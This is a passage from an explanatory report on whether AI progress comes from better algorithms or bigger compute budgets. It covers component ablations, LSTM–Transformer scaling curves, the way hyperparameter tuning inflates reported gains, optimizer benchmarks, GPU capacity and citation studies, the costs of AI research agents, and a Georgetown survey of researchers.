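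In an ablation, researchers swap one part of a modern system for its older counterpart and measure how much more compute the system needs to reach a target loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3.

| Modern part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling the numbers inside the network) before each step | Normalization after each step | 1.87x |
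| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05x |

The combined gain is also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplication predicts that undoing four of the changes at once would reduce compute efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33, or 2.7 when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves. For the whole path from the older LSTM design to a modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the engine might run worse than it did in the Model T. Removing a single part also breaks its fit with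 the others, so the test exaggerates that part's contribution. Multiplying the speedups in a decade of papers therefore gives too large a total.

The experiments couldn't cover everything at this size. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2x), better datasets (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x) brings the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### LSTMs and Transformers as compute grows

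Their explanation for the missing factor is that a few inventions give larger gains at larger scales. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, was the leading kind of language model before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, on the same text and with learning rates tuned separately for each. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, they fitted these curves:

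LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)  
Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's curve is steeper. Cutting the excess loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes:

LSTM: (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067) = 98 times the compute  
Transformer: (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093) = 27 times the compute

The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 3.6 between those two points, close to the measured rise from 7.9x to 29x. By contrast, a Transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so those refinements help by roughly the same factor at every size tested.

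The other scale-dependent change came when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected OpenAI's mistaken 2020 advice on balancing model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the factor by which the mistake increased the compute needed. The factor is 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. A laboratory with a small budget therefore lost almost nothing by following the advice, and would have had trouble noticing that it was wrong.

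They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (by logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the total, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues have revised their figures. The first version of their study gave a total of 6,930x, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and other recent work still use.

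The totals are much less certain than the shares. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by a factor of about 65,000 in compute. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, and the curves still match the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The 3.7x is based on Hoffmann and colleagues' original scaling-law values, and the re-estimated values give about 2.4x. But the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation of the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

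### Progress that appears only when budgets grow

If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, measured algorithmic efficiency can rise for years without any new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives a simple example. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018, when the advantage is some factor N, and then only build bigger models until 2025, when the advantage has grown to 10N. The usual method of measurement would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years.

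The result also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token, with two older methods. They assume that compute grows 4.1x a year and that the mixture-of-experts design always gives a 2x gain over an ordinary Transformer.

Measured against LSTMs: 4.1 × 1.63 = 6.7x effective compute a year  
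Measured against ordinary Transformers: 4.1 × 1 = 4.1x effective compute a year

The 1.63 in the first line exists only because of the 4.1. If the developer's budget had stayed flat, both numbers would have been 1. The first line makes them look like separate causes that multiply to give effective compute, with the 1.63 as algorithmic progress. Crediting 4.1 to spending and 1.63 to research would suggest that progress continues at 63% a year after spending stops growing, which is wrong in this example. The same doubt applies to the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues attribute to shared methods, since their regression has no term for methods that work better at scale.

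Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the study's first version to estimate the size of the effect. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency relative to LSTMs rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, mostly because of the switch to Transformers.

This evidence supports the returns explanation. Part of the progress that seemed to come from better methods alone depended on bigger budgets, so compute contributed more than a simple comparison of old and new methods would suggest. Developers also have a reason to pay for large experiments, because an invention that helps little at small scale may help a great deal at large scale, and they can only find out by testing it there. Budgets can therefore produce results, as the two-way explanation requires.

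Small groups gained much less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the decade's algorithmic progress was worth perhaps 20x at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years. A group that ran only small experiments would have gained more from cheaper chips than from better methods.

### The dispute over measurement

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, has since become one of its critics. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, with error bars from 1.1x to 300x. The underlying data are sparse, and the 2024 model assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower once this assumption is corrected.

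Ho nevertheless thinks progress is fast, with a best guess of 10x a year once post-training is included and an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. One reason is that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. That comparison implies progress of 2x to 5x a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a much lower estimate for the learning methods themselves, roughly 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the corrected scaling law. Its author, who reports no experience training language models, also disputes an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that better methods now give about 4x a year. If a company whose chips do useful work 60% of the time buys more chips, that share might fall to 40% on the larger cluster until engineers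 bring it back to 60%. The engineers might report a 1.5x gain in efficiency, but an outsider who had already counted the extra chips at 60% would then count the same improvement twice.

The post tests its view on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of training, compared with $43,000 in 2019. It suggests this split of the 600-fold saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

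The individual factors are guesses, but they show how a spectacular fall in cost can leave only a modest share for new learning methods.

The main alternative explanation to scale-dependence is better data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for what remains after subtracting compute. To test this idea, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of seven model recipes and seven public text collections, from GPT-2's in 2019 to those of 2025, with equal compute, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe 3.7-fold.

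Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. When measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. Multiplying them gives 44x, but the newest recipe with the newest text improved on the 2019 pair by about 15x over six years, or 1.57x a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined architectural changes.

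The two explanations imply different effects of scale. Careful text filtering helps a small model, which has little capacity to waste, but Patel and Han suspect that it matters less for a large one. Forethought cites a paper which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. For mixture-of-experts designs, the gain may instead grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites one paper that estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that the gain rises with compute. If so, the scale-dependent share is larger than 88%.

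Epoch AI's essay accepts that both data and scale-dependence matter, but criticizes Gundlach and colleagues for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from tiny models. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year while training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Records of existing models can't easily settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too little data to test whether efficiency improves equally fast at 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so it assumes that it does.

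Part of the disagreement is about whether to count gains that appear only at scale. They should be included in a forecast of the best model of 2028 that assumes budgets keep rising, but not in an estimate of what would happen if spending stopped, or of how much past progress came from ideas rather than money.

### How tuning raises a score

Even a comparison with equal compute in each training run can be unfair if one method had more runs. Before training, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They usually try several combinations and report the best. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) worked out how much this practice raises the reported score.

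Suppose each trial gives a random score. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n of them are, so the probability of that is P(V ≤ v)^n, where V is the score of one trial. Summing over the possible scores gives the expected best:

Expected best of n = sum over v of v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

For scores spread evenly between a and b, this becomes a + (b − a) × n/(n + 1). If a method's scores range from 80 to 84:

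One trial: 80 + 4 × 1/2 = 82.0  
Nine trials: 80 + 4 × 9/10 = 83.6

More tuning can raise a method's reported score without any change to the method. Suppose an older method's best score averages 83.6 after nine tuning trials. A better rival, with scores between 80.5 and 84.5, would average 82.5 after one trial and appear worse by more than a point. The benefit of tuning shrinks quickly, and the older method would need ten more trials to go from 83.6 to 83.8.

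Dodge and colleagues found real comparisons in which the better method depended on the budget. In a test of classifying the sentiment of sentences, logistic regression beat a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, and lost when each had more. In another test, the best way to represent words changed twice as the time available grew from under two hours to ten days. They also estimated how much search it would take to match published scores. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, random search needed about 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor before its expected best score matched the one in the original paper. That paper had not reported how the settings were chosen.

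Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported the number of tuning trials. Readers of the other 90% couldn't tell how much of an improvement came from tuning. When a heavily tuned method beats a lightly tuned one, Dodge and colleagues write, the difference might be due to "the model or the budget (or both)". A win is safer evidence that a method is better when that method had the smaller tuning budget.

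Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is biased when researchers calculate it from a limited number of trials, and derived an unbiased alternative. In a follow-up, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators. The two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better than the unbiased one did, because they varied less from sample to sample. Neither paper disputes that more trials raise the best score.

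Tuning is one concrete way that budgets could drive compute growth. If reviewers want a new record and don't ask how many trials it took, a group can use spare compute to get a paper published without learning anything about methods. The extra 1.6 points are still a real gain for someone who just wants to use the model.

### Optimizers against a well-tuned baseline

The largest careful study of this effect in language models compares optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has been the standard for years, and many researchers have claimed that alternatives train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times as much text as the scaling law of Hoffmann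 and colleagues recommends.

They tuned every optimizer the same way, changing one setting at a time, keeping the change if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and repeating until nothing helped. They then fitted a curve for AdamW to find how much text it would need to match each other optimizer. If AdamW needed 1.3 times as much text, the other optimizer had a speedup of 1.3x.

Much of the claimed progress had come from weak baselines. Many earlier papers compared their optimizer with AdamW as set up for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that setup made AdamW nearly twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer's speedup exceeded 1.4x, and for the best ones, such as Muon and Soap, it fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's average score on ten benchmarks was 66.98, and AdamW's was 67.15. Wen and colleagues'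 fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Later papers disagree about the decline, and the dispute is again over tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used a theoretical rule to adjust the settings for model size and found that Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) likewise cites evidence that gains can vanish when researchers scale the settings incorrectly. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) found that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text as Muon, and that Muon's advantage stayed roughly constant as training got longer. The Chinese developer Moonshot was confident enough in a variant of Muon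 to use it in the expensive training run for its large Kimi K2 model.

A speedup of about 1.4x now looks more likely than either 2x or 1.1x. It would cut the compute a developer needs for training by almost 30%, which is worthwhile, but compute for the largest models grows by a factor of 1.4 in under three months.

Tuning could also affect the LSTM result. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates at eleven sizes of each design, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Some of the Transformer's 352x might then reflect the effort put into tuning it.

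### What small experiments leave open

All these experiments used far less compute than commercial training runs. The largest runs by Patel and Han used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one fifty-millionth of the estimated compute for Grok 4. A method's ranking can change over such a large difference in compute, as the changing gap between LSTMs and Transformers shows.

Experiments with small models also don't show the full value of improvements that make large runs possible. In a cluster of many thousands of chips, memory fills up and training can suddenly become unstable. A technique that prevents these problems may give no measurable gain in a small model that doesn't have them, but without it a developer couldn't use the larger budget. Patel and Han think research on model design contributed mainly by making larger runs possible. Such techniques make the effects of methods and compute even harder to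 separate.

Post-training is a bigger gap in the evidence, because much of OpenAI's recent progress came from it. OpenAI has published charts of test scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning, but according to Forethought, no study has cleanly measured how the compute-equivalent gain from this training changes with scale. Forethought thinks the gain probably rises with scale, since a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reinforce its successes, and small models rarely solve any. Frontier companies may have better evidence from their own experiments, but they have a commercial reason not to publish it.

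Researchers could test the LSTM extrapolation more cheaply. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight older chips. Training a single LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about one twenty-fourth of GPT-3's compute, would show whether the curve holds at the 2023 level. That run would cost roughly $14,000 to $27,000 on H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed and priced at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. The real price would be several times higher, because an LSTM processes tokens one after another and would leave much of each chip idle. The researchers would also have to pay for tuning.

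## Publication records: hardware, citations and awards

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. The median language-processing paper of 2025 reported hardware equal to about four A100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2020. OpenAI's hardware was roughly 200,000 times faster in total. Groups working at the smaller scale rarely publish accounts of their spending, so their papers are the best evidence of what they used and what they gained from it.

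### Measuring hardware from papers

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Shuai Chen and colleagues at Nanjing University of Science and Technology searched 13,921 papers for the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) used in each paper's experiments. The papers came from the 2020 to 2025 main programs of three language-processing conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL.

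Chen and colleagues first labeled 400 papers by hand. Two people independently read 120 of them and agreed on the type of GPU in 91% and on the number in 88%. The team then tested four language models against the hand labels and chose DeepSeek-V3.2 to read the full collection. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the true answers it found, was 0.879 when both type and number had to match. They removed each paper's introduction and related-work section beforehand to avoid crediting authors with other people's hardware. Most of the 400 test papers came from EMNLP 2025, so the accuracy on older papers is less certain.

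They measured each paper's hardware with this formula:

Capacity = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

The A100 has a peak speed of 312 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), so a paper that reports using eight of them is counted as having 2,496 TFLOP/s. If a paper lists several setups, only the largest counts, because adding them up could count the same hardware twice. 5,360 of the papers (38.5%) gave both the type of hardware and the number of units, and that share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

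### Faster chips in similar numbers

The median setup's capacity rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, a 13.7-fold increase. That is 1.7x a year, compared with 5x a year for the training compute of frontier language models. In 2020 the median setup had a lower rated speed than a single V100, the A100's predecessor.

Most of the growth came from newer chips and moderately sized setups. In 2020, 49.5% of papers used one or two GPUs, so the median was already about three, compared with four for the whole period. By 2025, the share using one or two had fallen to 35.9%, but only 11.7% used nine or more.

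Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found similar numbers in a different set of papers. They identified 5,889 papers on foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks, at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median was again four GPUs, and in each year most projects used between one and eight.

Publication records are consistent with groups using whatever hardware becomes available. The V100, released in 2017, remained the most common chip until 2022. The A100 replaced it in 2023, three years after its own release, and the H100, released in 2022, was still in the minority in 2025. GPU counts also tend to be powers of two, which Hao and colleagues attribute to the way institutions buy clusters. A group that chose hardware to suit each experiment would sometimes want three or six GPUs, though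 software often divides work most easily among two, four or eight.

Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. With price-performance improving 1.35x a year, a constant hardware budget would have bought about 4.5 times as much capacity after five years. The remaining factor of three could come from larger budgets, access to shared clusters, or a change in which groups report their hardware.

The median paper's largest GPU had 16 GB of memory in 2020 and nearly 48 GB in 2025. A model with 13 billion parameters takes 26 GB to load at two bytes per parameter, so most groups in 2020 could not have run one on a single GPU. Research questions also changed as companies released larger models for anyone to download, and researchers needed bigger GPUs to study them. The growth in GPU memory therefore also fits the returns explanation, if the larger hardware led to better research.

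### What the extra hardware went with

Hardware is distributed much more unequally among papers than citations or awards are. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 whose hardware capacity is known, the top 20% by capacity had 84–90% of the total capacity each year, but received 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. On average, a paper in this group had 21 to 36 times the capacity of the other papers and 1.5 to 1.9 times the citations. Of the papers in the top 20%, 85.5% were not among the most-cited tenth for their conference and year.

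Either waste or diminishing returns could produce this gap. If each tenfold increase in hardware added a fixed percentage to a paper's citations, the papers with the most hardware would have a far larger share of the hardware than of the citations, even if every group had spent sensibly.

Chen and colleagues estimated the return with a regression on 2,194 papers. The regression compares papers from the same conference and year, and adjusts for topic, team size and number of organizations. The second column below shows the effect of total capacity, and the third shows the effect of having more GPUs of the same generation.

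| Measure of impact | Ten times the capacity | Ten times as many GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Citation percentile within topic and year | +3.5 points | +4.6 points |
| Citation percentile in the OpenAlex database | +1.3 points (not significant) | +2.0 points (borderline) |
| Expected number of citations | +61% | +69% |
| Chance of being in the most-cited tenth | +3.8 points | +4.4 points |
| Chance of winning an award | +0.9 points (borderline) | +1.3 points |

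The main result is that a tenfold increase in capacity is associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). At that rate, moving from one A100 to eight would take a paper from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Adding capacity to the regression increases the share of variation it explains by only 0.42 percentage points.

The last figure is easy to misread because citations are hard to predict from anything in the data: the other variables together explain only about 9% of the variation in citations. A factor can also have a worthwhile effect on the average paper while explaining little of the difference between papers. The 3.5 points, a modest amount, are a better guide to the return.

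The link between hardware and citations is stronger for very successful papers. Ten times the computing capacity is associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of being in the most-cited 5%, which nearly doubles the chance for a typical paper. A group that hopes for one major success therefore has more reason to want hardware than the average citation percentile suggests.

Some of this advantage probably comes from the researchers rather than their GPUs. Among papers with full data, the estimate fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points when Chen and colleagues also adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, experience and institutional standing. They found a slightly larger effect, 4.6 points, in Findings, a secondary publication track at the same conferences. The award results are based on only 111 winning papers. Using more GPUs was associated with better odds of an award, but using newer ones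 was not.

### Where the studies disagree

Hao and colleagues also found that groups with more computing power tend to get more citations. In their data, citations were only modestly linked to the number of GPUs and more strongly linked to total speed, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the number of GPUs had the more consistent link.

The studies' different methods probably explain much of this. Hao and colleagues compared institutions by their average citations per paper, without adjusting for topic or year, so a famous company with the newest chips would strengthen the link between speed and citations. Chen and colleagues compared individual papers from the same year, when most groups were using similar chips. Their comparison is fairer, although neither study can show that the hardware caused the citations.

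Hao and colleagues also compared accepted papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn ICLR submissions. The accepted papers had somewhat more GPUs on average, but the distributions were very similar. This counts against the idea that reviewers simply reward scale, as does the official guidance at some conferences. COLM, a language-model conference, asks reviewers to remember that most researchers don't have large-scale compute. Groups may still expect reviewers to want large experiments and never submit smaller ones, which a comparison of submitted papers would not detect. Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more GPU power makes publication at top conferences more likely, a stronger claim than their comparison supports.

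The studies also differ on how companies compare with universities. Among the conference papers that Chen and colleagues analyzed, those with an industry author reported 85% more capacity. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference, but they classified each paper by its senior author alone, so a paper with a senior author from a university and several company co-authors would count as academic.

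### Topics that universities left

Comparing papers on the same topic misses one possible benefit of hardware, the ability to work on the topic at all. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined this by tracking which kinds of institution worked on what. Among models in the top quarter by compute for their time, the share produced by universities fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. At NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

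Researchers counted compute-related words such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "billion" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers on 25 machine learning topics from 2012 to 2021. When the use of these words on a topic rose by 10%, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.7%. The fall was larger in language modeling, at 2.8%.

The word count is a crude measure because the list includes "size", "memory", "days" and "deeper", which also appear in papers that need little compute, and because companies may advertise scale more than universities do. It is also unclear whether rising costs pushed academics out or companies entered topics that interested them and brought large experiments along. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academics may also care less about small improvements in a well-explored area. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed have tried to isolate the effect of access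 to compute.

Many academics adapted by studying models that companies had already trained. The number of NeurIPS papers about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Only 13% of the later papers that Hao and colleagues collected dealt mainly with the first phase of training, and Meta's downloadable Llama models were the most widely used. A company has already paid for most of the compute, which helps explain how a group with four GPUs can work on large language models.

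Chen and colleagues found a small return of 3.5 points when they compared papers within topics. That figure measures what hardware adds after a group has chosen its topic. If more hardware also lets a group enter a popular topic where every paper gets more citations, the comparison leaves out that benefit.

### What a weak link to citations can mean

Capacity also differs from compute. Eight A100s have the same capacity whether they run for an hour or a month, but the month-long run uses about 720 times as much compute, a far larger increase than the growth in median capacity since 2020. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that named their GPUs. Only 92 gave any information about use, such as running time or the number of runs, and those details varied too much to combine.

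Random error of this kind makes a real return look smaller:

Measured return = true return × share of the variation in capacity that reflects real compute

If that share were one half, the true return would be about 7 percentile points instead of 3.5. This correction assumes the errors are unrelated to citations and the other variables, which nobody can verify from the papers.

Many papers also omit their GPU counts. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, authors gave the number of GPUs for 288 papers, but human readers found it in only 172 of the published texts, and the software used for the main analysis found it in 116. The researchers could compare the published number with the author's answer for 140 papers. In 46% of these, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, partly for experiments they left out. Published hardware figures therefore understate the compute needed to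 reach a result, just as the figure for a final training run understates a company's development compute.

Even perfect data on compute would not settle whether groups use it well. Suppose one group studies grammar with a single GPU, another trains a model to write code with 16, and each paper gets 20 citations. The data would show no return to the extra hardware. The second group may have needed all 16 GPUs, which would be sensible spending on a different kind of problem. Or it may have needed only four and used the rest because they were free or because it expected reviewers to ask for a larger experiment, which would be waste. The publication record would look the same in both cases.

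Citations and awards are also poor measures of research value, since they measure attention. A paper may attract attention because its large experiment produced a better result, as the returns explanation holds, or because scale impresses readers, as the budget explanation holds. Percentiles also can't show improvement across the whole field. If every group doubled its hardware and every paper improved, the average paper would still be at the 50th percentile. A positive return on this measure could come entirely from groups overtaking each other, which would give each group a reason to buy more GPUs even if the field gained nothing.

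The evidence for ordinary research groups leans toward the budget explanation, mainly because their hardware changes as they replace old chips and is only modestly linked to recognition. It is much weaker evidence that the extra hardware was wasted.

### Paying for research by the token

Hardware records are becoming less useful because many groups now pay to use a company's model over the internet. Their papers may list no GPUs even though the company's chips did a great deal of computing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an extreme case. The two Purdue University researchers worked with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. They gave the agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and instructions to make progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas.

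The agents ran on one machine through subscriptions costing $800 a month. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. In that time the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in areas such as optimization and thermodynamics, including 22 complete drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months, and nobody yet knows how many of the 45 are correct, new and useful.

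Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that research results now depend on inference compute along a single curve. They place their own runs at the low end and, at the high end, OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which about 10,000 agents found in 88 hours. By an outside estimate, a customer would pay several million dollars for that work. But two efforts with different models and goals can't establish a curve, and they did not repeat their own runs with less compute.

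*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight machine learning research problems, each with one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The model chose the experiments, and a second AI agent carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 made better use of the chip when it did more reasoning. The highest setting, which made it keep thinking while experiments ran, reduced the chip time needed by a factor of 1.38 compared with the next highest, but raised the total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the result is consistent with no improvement.

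A rough calculation from their costs shows who would gain from the extra thinking if the 1.38 is right:

Extra cost of thinking: about $140 per run  
Chip time saved: 40 − 40/1.38 = 11 hours  
Break-even cost of experiments: 140/11 = about $13 an hour

At the study's price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, the extra inference compute saves money only if each experiment uses more than about five chips at once. A typical academic group would do better to spend the money on more chip time, while a company with a large cluster could save a great deal. Inference compute may therefore be worth most to the groups with the most hardware.

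The newest model gave a clearer advantage than extra thinking did. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time of the best human expert on each problem, and its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The tasks had quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. Still, a group that wants the most results per dollar now has a reason to move money from salaries to compute. Info Data's *Ai, la nuova età dell'oro della ricerca scientifica potrebbe costarci molto* (2026) reports that Stanford professor James Zou spent $100,000 in a year on AI models for one laboratory, about the cost of a postdoctoral researcher, and considers the expense worthwhile.

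Gusev and Bernal Neira worry that when equally able researchers compete with different budgets, the better-funded one will produce more work, and hiring committees and funders will credit the researcher rather than the budget. If committees count papers, a larger budget produces a stronger record, which attracts a still larger budget. This cycle could reward scale itself even if nobody had checked most of the papers. They want institutions to stop counting papers and to judge results by whether they are correct, new and useful.

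Such judgments would require groups to report what they spent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, says that an AI agent that makes ten times as many model calls may simply be more expensive. Dodge and colleagues made the same point about tuning.

Falling prices will help poorer groups to some extent. But Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the price of the most capable model has risen, and by the time poorer groups can do what richer ones do today, the richer ones will have moved on to more capable models.

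They also ask whether universities should provide compute as a shared resource, like a library. Some Chinese universities have started to. Xataka's *China convierte la IA en material escolar* reports that the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics gives each student and staff member up to 100 million tokens a week and lets research teams apply for more. At the full allowance, one person would need 25 years to receive as many tokens as OpenAI's agents wrote in their 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem.

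## Surveys of researchers about their need for compute

Published papers report the hardware researchers used, but not what they would have done with more or what they would give up to get it. The most direct survey on those questions comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET surveyed US researchers in June and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

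### The Georgetown survey

CSET published a report on the survey results in 2023, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues analyzed them further in *Resource Democratization* (2024). The survey team collected email addresses for 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 people in industry found through LinkedIn. The survey was completed by 410 people and partly answered by another 123. If every address received an invitation, the response rate was about 1.7%, including partial responses. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities and 29% in industry.

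With so few responses, the sample could be biased in either direction. People short of compute may have been more willing to answer questions about it, which would exaggerate the shortage. But the list leaves out most people whose lack of compute kept them from publishing in a leading venue, which would understate it. CSET also gathered 47 responses through its networks, and adding them didn't change the main results.

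Asked about their most significant project of the previous five years, 90% of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Researchers have some interest in saying that talent matters most, since they supply it.

The survey asked what respondents would spend on first if their project's budget doubled, a question that is harder to answer in a flattering way. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Only about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. If the budget explanation were right, nearly all of the extra money would go to compute, so these answers count against it for most ordinary groups. They are weaker evidence than actual spending, partly because a newly hired researcher also needs chips. In addition, 82%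 of the academics used computers on their own premises, often already paid for, so they had less reason to spend project money on compute.

Lack of compute more often changed how researchers carried out a project than whether they started it. Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Shortages of data or people led them to reject or abandon projects more often than lack of compute did.

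For 67% of respondents, their most significant project was also their most compute-intensive. For someone who had worked on five projects, this would happen by chance only 20% of the time. Compute may have made these projects significant, which would fit the returns explanation, but researchers may also have given the most compute to ideas that already looked promising.

Academics reported spending less on compute than industry researchers did, but using about as many GPU-hours. The same number of GPU-hours can represent different amounts of compute, because an A100 can do more than four times as much arithmetic in an hour as an RTX 3090, a cheaper chip common in universities. The industry responses are also of little use for understanding frontier training, because the survey's highest answer was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", while the low estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 216 million GPU-hours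 (100,000 chips running for 90 days).

### Why heavy users want more

Researchers who had used more compute were more worried that a lack of it would limit their future contributions, and academics who had used the most were the most worried. Heavy users had also changed their plans more often because they lacked compute, and CSET found that they were more likely to make compute their first priority if given a larger budget. The top group had used over 50,000 GPU-hours on one project, equivalent to running eight GPUs for almost nine months.

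The researchers with the least compute were not the ones who most wanted more, as we would expect if everyone did similar work and each additional GPU-hour were worth less than the last. One reason may be that returns are higher in the heavy users' fields. A group that trains language models can gain more from another thousand GPU-hours than a group that proves theorems. Heavy users were also more likely to say that compute had driven AI's progress and would continue to, though people who have built their careers on large experiments might believe that whether or not it is true.

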